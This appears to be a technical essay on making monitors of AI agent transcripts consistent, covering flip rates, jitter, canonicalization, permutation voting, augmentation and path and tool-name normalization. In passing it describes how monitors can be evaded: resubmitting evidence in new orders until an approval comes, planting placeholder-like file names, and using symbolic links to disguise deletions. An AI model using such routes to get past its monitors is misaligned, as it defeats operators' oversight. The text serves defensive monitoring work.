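# Canonicalization, renaming and permutation voting for consistent monitors of AI agent transcripts

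## What it means for a transcript monitor to be consistent

An AI agent is a language model that works by calling tools, for example to read files, run commands or send messages. It uses each result to choose its next call. The software around the agent keeps a transcript of the run, which is an ordered record of the user's messages, the tool calls and the tool results. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives "trace" and "trajectory" as other names for the transcript.

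A transcript monitor is a second model that reads an agent's transcript and judges whether the agent behaved acceptably. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Trace grading* describes nearly the same activity, assigning scores or labels to an agent's log. Researchers who use such a model for evaluation usually call it a judge. According to IT Brief Australia, OpenAI ran a monitor for five months over tens of millions of its internal coding transcripts.

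Some monitors return a label directly. Others return a score, say from 0 to 1, where a higher number means more suspicious behaviour, and an operator picks a threshold that turns the score into a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". A small change in score can then change the verdict if it crosses the threshold. With a threshold of 0.70, a move from 0.68 to 0.72 changes the verdict, but a move from 0.10 to 0.40 does not. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) found this effect when they reworded a judge's safety policy but kept the transcripts the same. The ranking of the transcripts changed little (rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.94), yet 2.9 to 7.4 percent of them crossed the pass/fail line.

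### A running example

A user, Ana, asks an agent to archive last month's billing logs and then delete the originals. The agent takes five steps.

| Step | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| s1 | Reads a retention rule in /home/ana/billing/ with the tool read_file |
| s2 | Lists the files in /var/log/billing/ |
| s3 | Writes an archive of last month's logs to /mnt/backup/ |
| s4 | Verifies that the archive is complete and readable |
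| s5 | Deletes the original logs |

Suppose the retention rule allows all this, so the right verdict is "safe". Now take four variants of the transcript, each differing from the original in one respect.

| Variant | Difference from the original | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed | The user is raj instead of ana, and the reading tool is fs.read instead of read_file | Safe |
| Swapped | s2 comes before s1 | Safe |
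| Payroll | s5 deletes the payroll logs | Unsafe |
| Early deletion | s5 comes before s4 | Unsafe |

The first two differences are meaning-preserving changes, which means they don't affect anything the verdict should depend on. Transcripts that such changes can turn into one another form an equivalence class. The original's class contains the renamed variant, the swapped variant, the variant with both changes, and the corresponding variants for every other user name. A monitor *f* is invariant if it gives the same output for every member of a class, so *f(x) = f(x′)* whenever *x* and *x′* belong to the same class. Many monitors don't always give the same answer to the same input. For these, invariance requires the probability of "unsafe" to be equal for *x* and *x′*.

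Renaming preserves a transcript's meaning only if the new name replaces the old one everywhere. If the request still comes from Ana and only the path changes to /home/raj/, the agent has gone into another user's directory, and a monitor would be right to flag it. Consistent replacement is called alpha-renaming, and it leaves unchanged which mentions refer to the same thing. Even a consistent renaming can change the correct verdict if a policy gives Ana a permission that Raj lacks.

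In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) give the general rule that the claim under test decides what counts as content, and that the evaluator should declare before the runs which inputs are equivalent. In their tests, which included models that approve or block an agent's proposed tool calls, they shuffled only evidence with no inherent order and treated the order of conversation turns as content. The swapped variant therefore goes further than they would by default. It rests on the argument that the two swapped steps only read and neither uses the other's result.

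### Flip rate, jitter and excess flip rate

The flip rate is the share of transcripts whose verdict changes after a given edit. Measuring it doesn't require knowing which verdicts are correct. Software testers call this approach metamorphic testing. When they have no answer key, they specify how the outputs for two related inputs should relate and look for violations. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) applied it to models that solve science problems, using edits such as reordering independent facts. A monitor should give the original and the renamed transcript the same verdict. If the verdicts differ, one of them is wrong, so a flip rate of 8 percent means an error rate of at least 4 percent, averaged over the two versions.

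A flip does not show that the edit caused it. Anthropic's guide lists non-determinism among the weaknesses of model-based graders, and a non-deterministic monitor will change some verdicts even when the input stays the same. Jitter is the share of verdicts that change when the identical input is run again. The excess flip rate is the flip rate minus the jitter, and it estimates the edit's contribution.

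A hypothetical example shows why the subtraction is needed. Two monitors each read 1,000 transcripts, read them again unchanged, and then read renamed copies.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that change after renaming | 80 (8.0%) | 50 (5.0%) |
| Verdicts that change on an identical rerun | 65 (6.5%) | 5 (0.5%) |
| Excess flip rate | 1.5% | 4.5% |

A has the higher raw flip rate, but most of its changes would have happened anyway, while nearly all of B's come from the new names. An engineer fixing A should look at its randomness first, because new file names will do little for it. For B, the engineer should start with the names, because reducing randomness will do little. The ranking of real judges can reverse in the same way. In the policy-rewording experiments of Weng and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini flipped about 8 percent of its verdicts and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 4 percent,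 but after subtracting the flips that would have happened anyway, the figures were 1.1 and 3.6 percent.

Weng and colleagues measured jitter by running each prompt three times and counting how many of the three pairs of verdicts disagreed. Jitter reached 6.8 percent even though they set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero. Running each prompt six times changed the jitter by at most 0.4 percentage points, so three runs seem to be enough for an average over a few hundred transcripts.

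The excess flip rate has a blind spot. Take one transcript, and let *p* be the probability that the monitor calls the original unsafe and *q* the probability that it calls the edited copy unsafe. If the runs are independent, then:

- the chance of a flip is *p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)*;
- the chance that two runs on the original disagree is *2p(1 − p)*;
- the difference between them is *(q − p)(1 − 2p)*.

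The last expression is zero when *q = p*, as it should be, but also whenever *p* is one half. In an example from Bounite and Iklassov, a probability that rises from 0.5 to 0.6 produces no excess, because both kinds of disagreement occur half the time. The expression can also be negative, so a negative excess is not necessarily due to sampling error. One can fix this by also rerunning the edited copy and subtracting the average of the two jitters. The result is *(p − q)²*, which is zero only when the probabilities agree. In the example it is 0.01, which takes many runs to detect, so Bounite and Iklassov recommend comparing outcome frequencies over repeated runs when the server is not deterministic.

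Low jitter is not evidence of invariance. Bounite and Iklassov ran an agent on a security benchmark in which a random seed happened to decide the order of the agent's tool list. Reruns with the same seed reproduced all 400 verdicts, but 59 of the 400 differed between two of the seeds. Fixing the seed would have made every rerun agree and hidden the dependence on tool order.

### Invariance is not accuracy

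A monitor that always answers "safe" is perfectly invariant. Its flip rate, jitter and excess flip rate are all zero, but it also approves harmful actions such as the deletion of the payroll logs. A monitor that answers by coin toss also has an excess flip rate of zero, since its verdicts change half the time with or without an edit. Because neither monitor's verdicts depend on what the agent did, any test of invariance needs a companion test of sensitivity, with edits that should change the verdict.

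*Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines both halves in one requirement. The same events should get the same verdict however the evidence looks, and the verdict should change when an intervention turns success into failure. The paper tests judges on image sequences from small grid-world games, where a simulator determines whether a run succeeded. GPT-5.4's verdicts agreed 100 percent of the time between frames shown as one composite picture and frames shown as separate images. But it accepted only 6 percent of the successful runs (one of 18), a problem the agreement score did not reveal. On a second task, which supplied reference material, the same model accepted 75 percent of the successes, so the near-constant "failure" verdict was not a fixed trait of the model.

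Zhang and colleagues avoid this trap by counting matched pairs, a measure that carries over easily to transcripts. A monitor earns a point only if it approves the acceptable run and rejects its altered twin. With 100 such pairs, the always-"safe" monitor scores 0 and a coin flip scores about 25. Weng's team added a different test, switching from a strict policy to a lenient one, because a judge that ignored the policy would pass any rewording test but fail this one. Anthropic's guide similarly recommends including cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not.

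Tests of this sort are easy to label when the tester makes the alteration. *trajectory-judge* (2026) describes an audit of judges on multi-step tool transcripts whose labels are correct by construction, so any flag on a clean run counts as a false positive. In the running example, the right verdict on the payroll variant is likewise known because a single argument of a single tool call has changed, from logs the agent had archived to logs it had not. *BabelJudge* (2026) calls the failure to notice such a change "argument blindness".

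The two unsafe variants also show how easily a fix for one kind of instability can go too far. A monitor that never saw directory names would treat Ana and Raj alike, but it would also treat billing and payroll alike. A monitor that took the five steps as an unordered set would be unaffected by the swap of s1 and s2, but it could not detect early deletion, because that variant contains the same five steps. A monitor should be invariant only within the equivalence class. Even then it may not be accurate, because it can be wrong about every member of a class in the same way, and no flip will reveal the error.

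### What inconsistent verdicts do in practice

Operators usually set a monitor's threshold using the transcripts they have. Suppose a team collects 10,000 harmless transcripts from a product whose tool is called read_file, and sets the threshold at 0.70 because only 1 percent of them score higher. The product then moves to a new tool library that calls the tool fs.read, and every score rises by 0.05. If another 3 percent of the transcripts used to score between 0.65 and 0.70, the monitor now flags 400 harmless runs instead of 100, though the agents are behaving the same way. A downward shift is worse, because violations that used to score just above the threshold go unflagged and nobody complains.

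Even a small excess flip rate can also change many verdicts. A rate of one in ten thousand would change 1,000 verdicts over ten million transcripts. The monitor that IT Brief Australia described produced about that many moderate-severity alerts in its five months.

Inconsistency also makes appeals and audits harder. An auditor checking why a monitor blocked a run may get the log from a different system, which abbreviates paths or lists parallel tool calls by finishing time. If the monitor labels this version "safe", neither the auditor nor the person whose agent was stopped can tell whether the first verdict was due to the agent's behaviour or the log's formatting.

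Someone may also exploit the instability. Bounite and Iklassov point out that the party who asks for approval of an action often assembles the evidence, and so chooses its order. If a refused request had an independent 20 percent chance of approval in each new order, five attempts would have a 67 percent chance of producing at least one approval. A gate that passed its tests in one order may therefore be weaker in deployment than its test results suggest. Most of the judges Bounite and Iklassov tested reversed many refusals when the order changed.

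There are three main remedies. Canonicalization replaces each transcript with one fixed representative of its equivalence class before the monitor reads it. For example, a neutral placeholder such as USER_1 replaces both ana and raj, and normalization maps read_file and fs.read to a single spelling. Permutation voting scores the transcript in several orders that keep every step after the steps it depends on, then combines the scores into one. This requires the monitor to read the whole transcript once for each order. Augmentation adds relabelled or reordered copies of the training examples, with their labels unchanged, so that the monitor learns to ignore these differences.

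## What canonicalization, averaging and augmentation can guarantee

Canonicalization makes any monitor exactly invariant, and so does averaging its scores over a whole equivalence class. An operator can rely on either method without knowing how the monitor works. Augmentation doesn't guarantee invariance. Most of the theory comes from research on images, molecules and point clouds. A point cloud is a set of points in space, such as a laser scan of a chair, and listing the points in a different order doesn't change the object they describe.

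### Two short proofs

Write *[x]* for the equivalence class of a transcript *x*, and *c(x)* for the transcript's canonical form, which lies in *[x]* and is the same for every member of the class. Let *f* be any monitor, and let *x* and *x′* share a class. Then:

- *f(c(x)) = f(c(x′))*, because *c(x)* and *c(x′)* are the same text;
- the mean of *f* over *[x]* equals the mean of *f* over *[x′]*, because *[x]* and *[x′]* are the same set.

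Thresholding an invariant score gives an invariant verdict. If the monitor is non-deterministic, its verdicts can still vary between runs, but both versions of a transcript have the same probability of an "unsafe" verdict, so the expected excess flip rate is zero.

The proof for canonicalization would also work for a function that replaced every transcript with a blank page. The requirement that *c(x)* lie in *[x]* rules this out, and it keeps the billing and payroll variants distinct because they belong to different classes. *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (Dym, Lawrence and Siegel, 2024) points out that both methods also leave an already invariant function unchanged. Applying them to a monitor that is already invariant therefore wastes compute but does no other harm.

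Canonicalization takes one pass, while full averaging takes one for each member of the class. Full averaging is feasible for the two orders of steps s1 and s2 in the running example, but infeasible for names. If a transcript mentions three users and the pool has 1,000 user names, there are 997,002,000 consistent ways to name them.

### Averaging over part of a class

An operator who can't afford the full average might score only a few versions. Whether the result is still invariant depends on how the operator chooses them. Suppose an agent makes three independent reads, A, B and C, so that all six orders are admissible. The operator can pay for two passes and decides to average the order received with its reverse. Take these hypothetical scores:

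| Order received | Its score | Score of the reverse | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| B, A, C | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

With a threshold of 0.65, the verdicts differ because the rule "received order plus its reverse" selects different texts depending on which version arrives. If the operator first sorts the reads alphabetically and then adds the reverse, the monitor always scores the orders A, B, C and C, B, A, so the average is 0.70 for every version. In general, a partial average is invariant for every monitor only if the set of texts scored is the same for every member of the class.

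Dym and colleagues express this condition through frames. A frame is a set of transformations chosen for each input. If the input is transformed, the set changes to match, so that applying it produces the same texts. Canonicalization uses a frame with a single transformation, and full averaging uses a frame with all of them.

Random sampling does not quite meet the condition. If the operator draws orders uniformly from the whole class, every version has the same expected score, but two runs can still disagree. They disagree less often as the number of sampled orders grows. Seeding the random generator from the canonical form removes this disagreement, because the draw then depends only on the class.

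A sample of orders can also be too small to help. Dym and colleagues turned images of handwritten digits into clouds of 100 points in random order and trained a simple network to recognize the digit. The network reached 25.5 percent accuracy with no treatment of order and 85.6 percent when the points were sorted from left to right. Sampled averaging over all orders, with one random order per training step and up to 25 at test time, reached only 22.6 percent. A hundred points have about 10¹⁵⁸ orders, so the same arrangement almost never came up twice. A transcript usually has far fewer admissible orders, and a pretrained monitor can already read most of them, so we shouldn't expect sampling to do this badly on transcripts.

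### Why augmentation gives no such guarantee

Augmentation changes the training examples but does not restrict which functions the monitor can compute. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues, 2020) argues that training on altered copies minimizes the average loss over all versions of each example, and a function can have a low average loss without being symmetric. Suppose a monitor gives scores of 0.9 and 0.7 to two versions of an unsafe transcript. The training loss may be small, and a threshold of 0.5 flags both versions, but a threshold of 0.8 flags only the first.

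Augmentation does guarantee that the best-fitting model is invariant if the model is linear, the loss is strictly convex and the transformations act linearly on the inputs. Transforming the model's weights doesn't change the augmented loss, and a strictly convex loss has only one minimum, so the transformation must leave that minimum where it is. Language models aren't linear and their training losses aren't convex in their weights, so this argument doesn't cover them.

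Lyle and colleagues also showed the failure in an experiment. They trained networks on images of handwritten digits and on copies rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. As training went on, predictions on new digits came to vary little between the four orientations, but the same networks' predictions on pictures of clothing varied more, so the networks had learned to ignore rotation only for digits. Averaging the predictions over the four orientations would have given zero variation on both kinds of image by construction. By analogy, a monitor trained on renamed coding transcripts might treat new coding transcripts consistently and still react to file names in a customer-service log.

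They recommend training with augmentation or sampled averaging, then averaging again in deployment. But a monitor trained with sampled averaging may get worse if its operator later cuts it to one pass to save money. In one of their experiments with this kind of training, the loss of the network's individual readings rose during training, and only the average over several rotations had a low loss.

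### Edits that are only nearly harmless

*A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (Chen, Dobriban and Lee, 2019) explains how averaging reduces the variance of a score. The variance has two parts, the variation between classes and the variation between versions within a class, and averaging over each class removes the second. If every version is equally likely to occur in the data, averaging also leaves the expected score unchanged. In a simulation with 100-dimensional data whose distribution stays the same when the coordinates are reversed, using both orders cut the mean squared error of an estimate roughly in half.

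The gain is less certain when the symmetry is only approximate. Chen and colleagues show that averaging then shifts the expected score by at most the Wasserstein distance between the scores on original and on transformed data, which is roughly how far the scores would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. The mean squared error falls by the within-class variance, plus or minus an error term that grows with this distance, so averaging can make an estimate worse.

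As a simplified example, suppose each ordering of the steps adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.10 to a monitor's score. A score from one order then has a mean squared error of 0.01. Averaging four orders lowers this to 0.0025, but if some of the reorderings alter the meaning slightly and shift the average score by *b*, the total is 0.0025 + *b²*. Averaging therefore reduces the error as long as *b* is below about 0.087.

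In transcripts, a shift can arise even if no reordering changes the correct verdict. The theorem requires transformed data to look like the original data, but agents use some admissible orders more often than others. For example, an agent usually reads the rule before it lists the files. If a monitor scores the usual order accurately and the unusual one inaccurately, averaging over both includes the inaccurate score in every result.

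When a task departs further from symmetry, enforcing invariance destroys information the task needs. *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks* (Benton, Finzi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a 6, which keeps its label under small rotations but eventually becomes a 9. The paper presents a method that learns from training data how much rotation to average over. In one test, the correct label depended on which of two video-game characters an image showed and whether the character was upright or upside down. The method learned to ignore tilts of up to about 45 degrees, while a network built to be invariant to all rotations couldn't tell upright from upside down. When the task was to predict the angle of a rotated face, the method learned no invariance at all.

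Limited rotations also show why "nearly the same" can't define an equivalence class. Small turns add up, and enough of them turn a 6 into a 9. A model that gives exactly the same answer before and after every small turn must therefore give the same answer for the 6 and the 9. Paths can have the same problem. Each step in shortening /var/log/billing/ to log/billing/ and then to log/ may look harmless, but /var/log/payroll/ can end up as log/ too. Benton and colleagues instead average over the limited range of rotations, which gives only approximate invariance because the ranges around two different starting angles overlap only partly.

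### How the methods compare on error bounds

An invariant monitor can still be wrong, so how each method affects accuracy also matters. *When and How to Canonize* (Sverdlov, Hordan and colleagues, 2026) studies the generalization gap, the difference between a model's loss on its training examples and its expected loss on new ones.

They measure the size of a set of inputs by its covering number. Choose a distance between inputs and a radius *ε*. The covering number *N* is the smallest number of balls of radius *ε* that together contain the whole set. If a model changes its output only gradually, a training example says something about every input in the same ball, and a set that needs more balls needs more examples. With *n* training examples, a maximum loss of *M* and a probability of at least *1 − δ*, the gap is at most

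*aε + M √((2N ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n)*,

where *a* depends on how steeply the model, the target and the loss can change. When *N* dominates the square root, quadrupling *N* doubles that term, and it takes four times as many examples to bring it back down.

The central inequality compares three covering numbers:

*N(classes) ≤ N(canonical forms) ≤ N(all inputs)*.

The right-hand part holds because the canonical forms are a subset of all inputs. For the left-hand part, the distance between two classes is the distance between their closest members. Two canonical forms are at least that far apart, so covering the canonical forms takes at least as many balls as covering the classes.

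A model that averages over whole classes, or is invariant by design, has the smallest bound because its *N* is the covering number for classes. An untreated model has the largest bound, and a canonicalized model lies between them or matches either, depending on the canonicalization. The covering number for all inputs is at most the covering number for classes times the size of the group of transformations, which limits how much the bounds can differ. With one pair of swappable steps, the group has two members, so the square-root term can grow by a factor of at most about 1.4. With ten steps in any order, the group has 3,628,800 members, so the term can grow by a factor of at most about 1,900.

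Sorting can be a good or a poor canonicalization. For a list of single numbers, ordinary sorting attains the smallest possible covering number. For points in a plane, sorting by the horizontal coordinate and breaking ties by the vertical one works badly when several points lie almost directly above one another, because a tiny sideways nudge can rearrange the whole list. For 20 points in a square with sides of length 1, and *ε* set to one quarter, the formulas of Sverdlov and colleagues give at most 1,771 balls for the classes and at least 2,097,152 for the sorted forms. A better option is to sort the points by their position along a Hilbert curve, a line that winds through the whole square so that neighbouring stretches stay close together. The covering number then grows polynomially with the number of points, rather than exponentially as it does with the coordinate sort.

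They also tested the ranking on trained networks. The figures are test accuracies in percent.

| Task and symmetry | Untreated | Canonicalized | Averaged or invariant by design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects from 40 classes, order of the points | 44.1 | 69.2 (simple sort), 74.2 (Hilbert curve) | 75.5 (invariant design) |
| The same objects, unknown signs of three axes | 72.9 | 74.2 | 76.0 (average) |
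| Handwritten digits, quarter turns | 94.7 | 95.5 and 96.5 (two versions) | 97.3 (average) |
| Digits stored as the weights of small networks | 16.3 | 31.1 | 86.7 (invariant design) |

The predicted ranking appears in every row, but some rows are stronger evidence for it than others. In the first and last rows, the invariant model has a different architecture from the others, which may account for part of its lead. Only the two middle rows compare canonicalization with actual averaging, where they differ by about 1 to 2 percentage points. In the task with unknown signs, augmentation matched canonicalization at 74.2 percent but took longer to train.

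Sverdlov and colleagues caution that their theorem ranks upper bounds, which may be far above the real gaps, and that the constant *a* may differ between methods. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) gives the same warning about an earlier ranking by Lyle and colleagues, in which averaging has the smallest bound and augmentation's computable bound is no better than ordinary training's. A model with a small generalization gap can still have a large error if it fits its training data poorly. Sverdlov and colleagues also cite a contrasting result by Tahmasebi and Jegelka that, in some settings, canonicalized models can approximate the target better than averaged ones and, with enough data, can have lower expected error.

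### Small changes that rearrange the canonical form

A function is continuous if sufficiently small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output. Dym and colleagues prove that no canonicalization with respect to order is continuous for point clouds with at least two points in at least two dimensions. They prove a similar result for rotations.

To see why, suppose a continuous canonicalization of two points, P and Q, lists P first. Now let the pair rotate gradually by 180 degrees around its midpoint. The points never meet, so the first entry can't jump from one to the other and must follow P throughout. At the end, P and Q have swapped places. The set of locations is the same as at the start, so the canonical form should be too, but its first entry is now Q's old location.

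A canonicalized model can be discontinuous even if the network inside it is smooth. Dym and colleagues show that, for reordered points, averaging over a frame with equal weights preserves continuity only if the frame includes all *n*! orders.

Unequal weights allow a solution that takes much less computation. The method sorts the points along several directions and weights each resulting order by the smallest gap between neighbouring points in that direction. This gap is near zero when an order is about to change, so the order has almost no weight when it changes. As long as no two points coincide, 100 points in a plane need 100 such orders. In the digit experiment, sampling 25 orders from weighted frames gave up to 88.7 percent accuracy, compared with 85.6 percent for the single left-to-right sort. Five samples only matched the sort, and one sample gave about 75 percent.

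*Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (Lin and Levie, 2025) restores continuity by letting the standard form depend on the network as well as the input. For each possible label, the method runs the network on different versions of the input and keeps the version that gives that label the highest score. In the paper's tests on molecules, proteins and point clouds, the method beat ordinary canonicalization, augmentation and invariant architectures.

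For a transcript monitor, the equivalent would be to take the highest suspicion score over the class. The maximum is invariant for the same reason as the mean, and a submitter can't lower it by reordering the evidence. But one mistakenly high score is enough to raise a false alarm. If each of six orders of a harmless transcript had an independent 2 percent chance of crossing the threshold, the maximum would cross it 11 percent of the time.

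### How much of this applies to transcripts

The two invariance proofs apply fully to transcripts because they use only the fact that every transcript belongs to exactly one class, but the other results need further assumptions.

Text is discrete, so there are no arbitrarily small changes and the theorem about continuity doesn't literally apply, but a similar problem remains. Suppose a canonicalization sorts independent steps by file path. Step s1 reads /home/ana/billing/ and s2 lists /var/log/billing/, so s1 comes first. If the logs were in /data/log/billing/, s2 would come first. In a transcript with hundreds of steps, one changed path could move a step far from the steps that explain it. Two nearly identical runs from different classes could then get different verdicts, and a test that compares only members of the same class would miss this. Sorting by placeholder wouldn't automatically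 help, because placeholders numbered by first appearance depend on the order of the steps.

The covering-number argument also works differently for text. If *ε* is smaller than the distance between any two different transcripts, each ball contains only one transcript. The number of canonical forms then equals the number of classes, and canonicalization has the same bound as averaging. But there are far more possible transcripts than examples in any training set, so the bound is useless when *ε* is this small. With a larger *ε*, the comparison between canonicalization and averaging depends on how distance between transcripts is measured, and there is no obvious right choice.

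Admissible reorderings pose a different difficulty because they do not form a group. In a group, every transformation applies to every input, any two combine into another, and each has an inverse. Swapping the fourth and fifth steps is harmless when both are independent reads, but in Ana's transcript it produces the early-deletion variant. Only two of the 120 orders of her five steps are admissible, because archiving, verification and deletion each depend on earlier steps. All 120 permutations together do form a group, but averaging over them would hide the early deletion. Consistent renamings within a fixed pool of names also form a group, provided the policy treats all those names alike. The rankings of Sverdlov and colleagues and the variance results of Chen and colleagues therefore fit renaming better than reordering. Lin and Levie's method doesn't require a group, but it needs a search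 over versions of each input.

In the canonicalization experiments, researchers trained the network on canonical forms. The biggest difference in transcript monitoring is that the monitor is often a pretrained language model that an operator only prompts, and it may rarely have seen a log full of labels like FILE_1. The bound on the generalization gap isn't useful here because there is no training set of canonical transcripts. The monitor will give the same output for every transcript in a class, but it may perform worse than it would on the original text.

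Lyle and colleagues show that for any fixed monitor and convex loss, the loss of the averaged score is never higher than the average loss of the separate scores. Suppose an unsafe transcript, with an ideal score of 1, gets 0.9 in one admissible order and 0.6 in the other. The squared errors are 0.01 and 0.16, which average 0.085. The averaged score of 0.75 has a squared error of 0.0625. Canonicalization lacks this guarantee because its squared error is either 0.01 or 0.16, depending on which order it selects.

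This guarantee compares the average only with a randomly chosen order. If agents nearly always produce the order that scores 0.9, scoring transcripts in the order they arrive is better. The guarantee also doesn't cover yes-or-no verdicts, because their error isn't convex. For example, if a monitor flags transcripts that score above 0.6 and gives an unsafe transcript 0.7, 0.7 and 0.2 in three orders, it is right in two of them. The average is 0.53, so the averaged monitor misses the transcript in all three.

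The invariance proof for canonicalization holds for any choice of representative, so an engineer can pick one that the monitor handles well. For example, read_file can be the standard spelling if it is a more familiar tool name than fs.read, and a common user name may work better than USER_1. Some evidence from text suggests that a single standard form isn't always best. In SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of characters, most molecules have many valid strings. Sverdlov and colleagues cite earlier findings that randomized strings often give better results than canonical ones as support for their ranking. But those models were trained on the randomized strings, so the findings don't show which form suits a monitor that hasn't been retrained. Finding out requires scoring labelled transcripts in both their original and canonical forms and comparing the errors.

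## How names, file paths and tool names are normalized in a transcript

Canonicalization makes a monitor invariant only if the operator can write a function *c* that turns every version of a transcript into the same text. Logicians solved a simpler form of this problem for variable names. Their method also works for user names, file paths and tool names, once the operator has decided which names are interchangeable.

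### Renaming in logic and programming

In the function *f(x) = x + y*, the name *x* is bound because the definition introduces it. OpenDSA's textbook chapter *Alpha-Conversion* explains that a bound name's value depends entirely on the argument passed to the function. The name *y* is free because its meaning comes from outside the definition. So *f(p) = p + y* is the same function, but *f(x) = x + z* may be a different one. Two expressions are alpha-equivalent if they differ only in their bound names.

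Renaming goes wrong when the new name already has another use. Changing *x* to *y* in *f(x) = x + y* gives *f(y) = y + y*, which doubles its argument instead of adding an outside value to it. Logicians call this error capture. Paulson (2024), in *Introduction to the λ-calculus*, cites the risk of capture as a reason the λ-calculus, a formal language for functions, needs a rule for renaming bound variables. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Lambda Calculus*, Alonzo Church at first allowed substitution only where no capture occurs.

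Capture can happen in transcripts too. If an agent works on a file actually named FILE_1 and the normalizer labels another file FILE_1, the two files will look like one. An agent could choose such a name on purpose. The normalizer can prevent this by reserving a format for placeholders and altering any original text that already has that format.

*Lambda Calculus Notation with Nameless Dummies* (de Bruijn, 1972) replaces each occurrence of a bound variable with a number giving its distance from the place that introduces the variable. *Hashing Modulo Alpha-Equivalence* (Maziarz, Ellis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a function that takes *x*, then *y*, and returns *x + 7y*. In de Bruijn's notation the body becomes *%1 + 7·%0*, where *%0* is the parameter introduced most recently and *%1* the one before it. Consistently renaming the parameters doesn't change this text, so a text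 comparison can test whether two whole expressions are alpha-equivalent.

The numbers are less reliable for parts of an expression. Maziarz and colleagues show that the same small function can get different numbers in two places because one copy is inside an extra function. Two different functions can also get identical numbers. A mixed notation called "locally nameless" avoids both errors by numbering only the names introduced within a part and keeping the names from outside it. The Lean theorem prover uses this notation.

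File paths fit the distinction between bound and free names less neatly. Nothing in Ana's transcript introduces /var/log/billing/ the way a function introduces its parameter. The directory existed before the run and other programs use it, so strictly speaking its name is free. Only names that the run creates, such as a temporary directory or a process number, are clearly bound. An operator who treats other names as interchangeable is making an additional assumption about what the verdict should depend on.

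Işık and Li (2026) state the assumption formally in *Names Don't Matter*. They divide a vocabulary into interchangeable and fixed tokens, and define an alpha-renaming as a one-to-one mapping that shuffles the interchangeable tokens among themselves and leaves the fixed ones unchanged. They describe the division as straightforward in practice, and give propositions in logic and bound variables in programs as examples. It is much harder in transcripts, because a single path can contain both kinds of token. In /home/ana/.ssh/id_rsa, the user name may be arbitrary, but the rest of the path indicates a private key.

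### Getting the calls into a common format

A normalizer needs to split each tool call into fields, such as the tool, its arguments and its result, before it can rename anything. Two public schemas help with this.

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for data about running software. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define a record for each tool execution, with fields for the tool's name, description and type, the call's identifier, the arguments and the result. The arguments and the result are opt-in, partly because they may contain sensitive information. A log without them would show that Ana's agent called a deletion tool, but not what it deleted, so the billing and payroll variants would look the same before any normalization. An operator who wants to monitor transcripts therefore has to switch both fields on.

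The schema allows any string as the tool's name, so read_file and fs.read are both valid. The arguments can be of any type, and one tool may use "path" where another uses "filename". The identifier is more helpful because it links a result to its call, even when several calls run in parallel. But in the example in OpenTelemetry's list of attributes, the identifier in the tool's response starts with a stray space, so a parser that compared exact strings would fail to link the two.

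The conventions are also still in "Development" status and keep changing. A version history by the database vendor Greptime (2026) lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model provider. OpenTelemetry tells existing software on version 1.36 or earlier to keep its current format by default. One company's logs may therefore contain several versions, and the normalizer has to identify which one it is reading.

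*Agent Data Protocol* (Song, Ramaneti and colleagues, 2025) defines a schema for combining training data from different agents. Each transcript alternates between actions and observations. An action is a message, a piece of code or a tool call with named arguments, and an observation is text or a web page. Each dataset needs one converter into the common format, and each agent framework needs one converter out of it, so the paper's 13 datasets and three frameworks need 16 converters instead of 39. A company with many agents and several monitors could save work in the same way.

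The protocol stores a piece of code as one string, however, so a deletion might be a tool call in one dataset and a few characters inside a script in another. In the 13 datasets of Song and colleagues, code made up 24 percent of actions on average, but the share ranged from none in several web-browsing datasets to 73 percent in a set of runs by the coding agent OpenHands. Neither schema standardizes the spelling of paths, lists equivalent tools, or marks when two different names refer to the same file, so the normalizer has to do all of this.

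### The renaming procedure

The normalizer resolves paths first. It joins each relative path to the agent's working directory at that moment, and it replaces a tilde with the home directory of the account running the command. If Ana's agent is working in /home/ana/, then billing/retention.txt and ~/billing/retention.txt both become /home/ana/billing/retention.txt. The normalizer must therefore track which account runs each command, as well as the working directory, which changes with each cd command.

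Symbolic links, which are files that point to another path, are harder to resolve. Suppose /srv/current is a link to /var/log/payroll/. The path /srv/current/../billing/ then leads to /var/log/billing/, because the two dots mean the parent of the directory that the link points to. A normalizer that simply cancelled "current/.." would wrongly produce /srv/billing/. Links can also make a harmful action look harmless. For example, deleting the files under /home/ana/billing/old/ would delete the payroll logs if "old" were a link to them.

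A transcript usually doesn't record where its links point, and a link may change after the run. Ideally, the software around the agent logs the resolved path at the time of each call. If it didn't, the normalizer should keep the path as written and mark it as unresolved, since a wrong guess could give two different files the same path.

Next, the normalizer translates tool names into one schema. A lookup table maps fs.read to read_file, maps "filename" to "path", and fills in default values that some logs omit. Shell commands need translating too, since cat reads a file just as read_file does. The lookup should depend on each tool's definition and version, because anyone can name a new tool read_file. Similar tools may also differ in ways that matter. For example, tar -t lists an archive's contents without comparing them to the originals. If the table mapped it to the same name as a full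 verification, the monitor couldn't detect that an agent had skipped step s4.

The normalizer then looks for every mention of each name in the arguments, shell commands, tool results and messages. A simple search-and-replace for "ana" would also alter "analysis", and it would miss paths that aren't written out in full. For example, `cd /var/log && rm -r billing` deletes `/var/log/billing/` without containing that path. A directory listing gives bare file names, which the normalizer has to attach to the listed directory. Some mentions can't be resolved from the text, such as the target of `rm -r $TARGET` when the log doesn't show the variable's value.

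Renaming only some mentions of a user can be worse than renaming none. If Ana's path becomes /home/USER_1/ but a tool result still lists the owner as ana, the file seems to belong to someone else.

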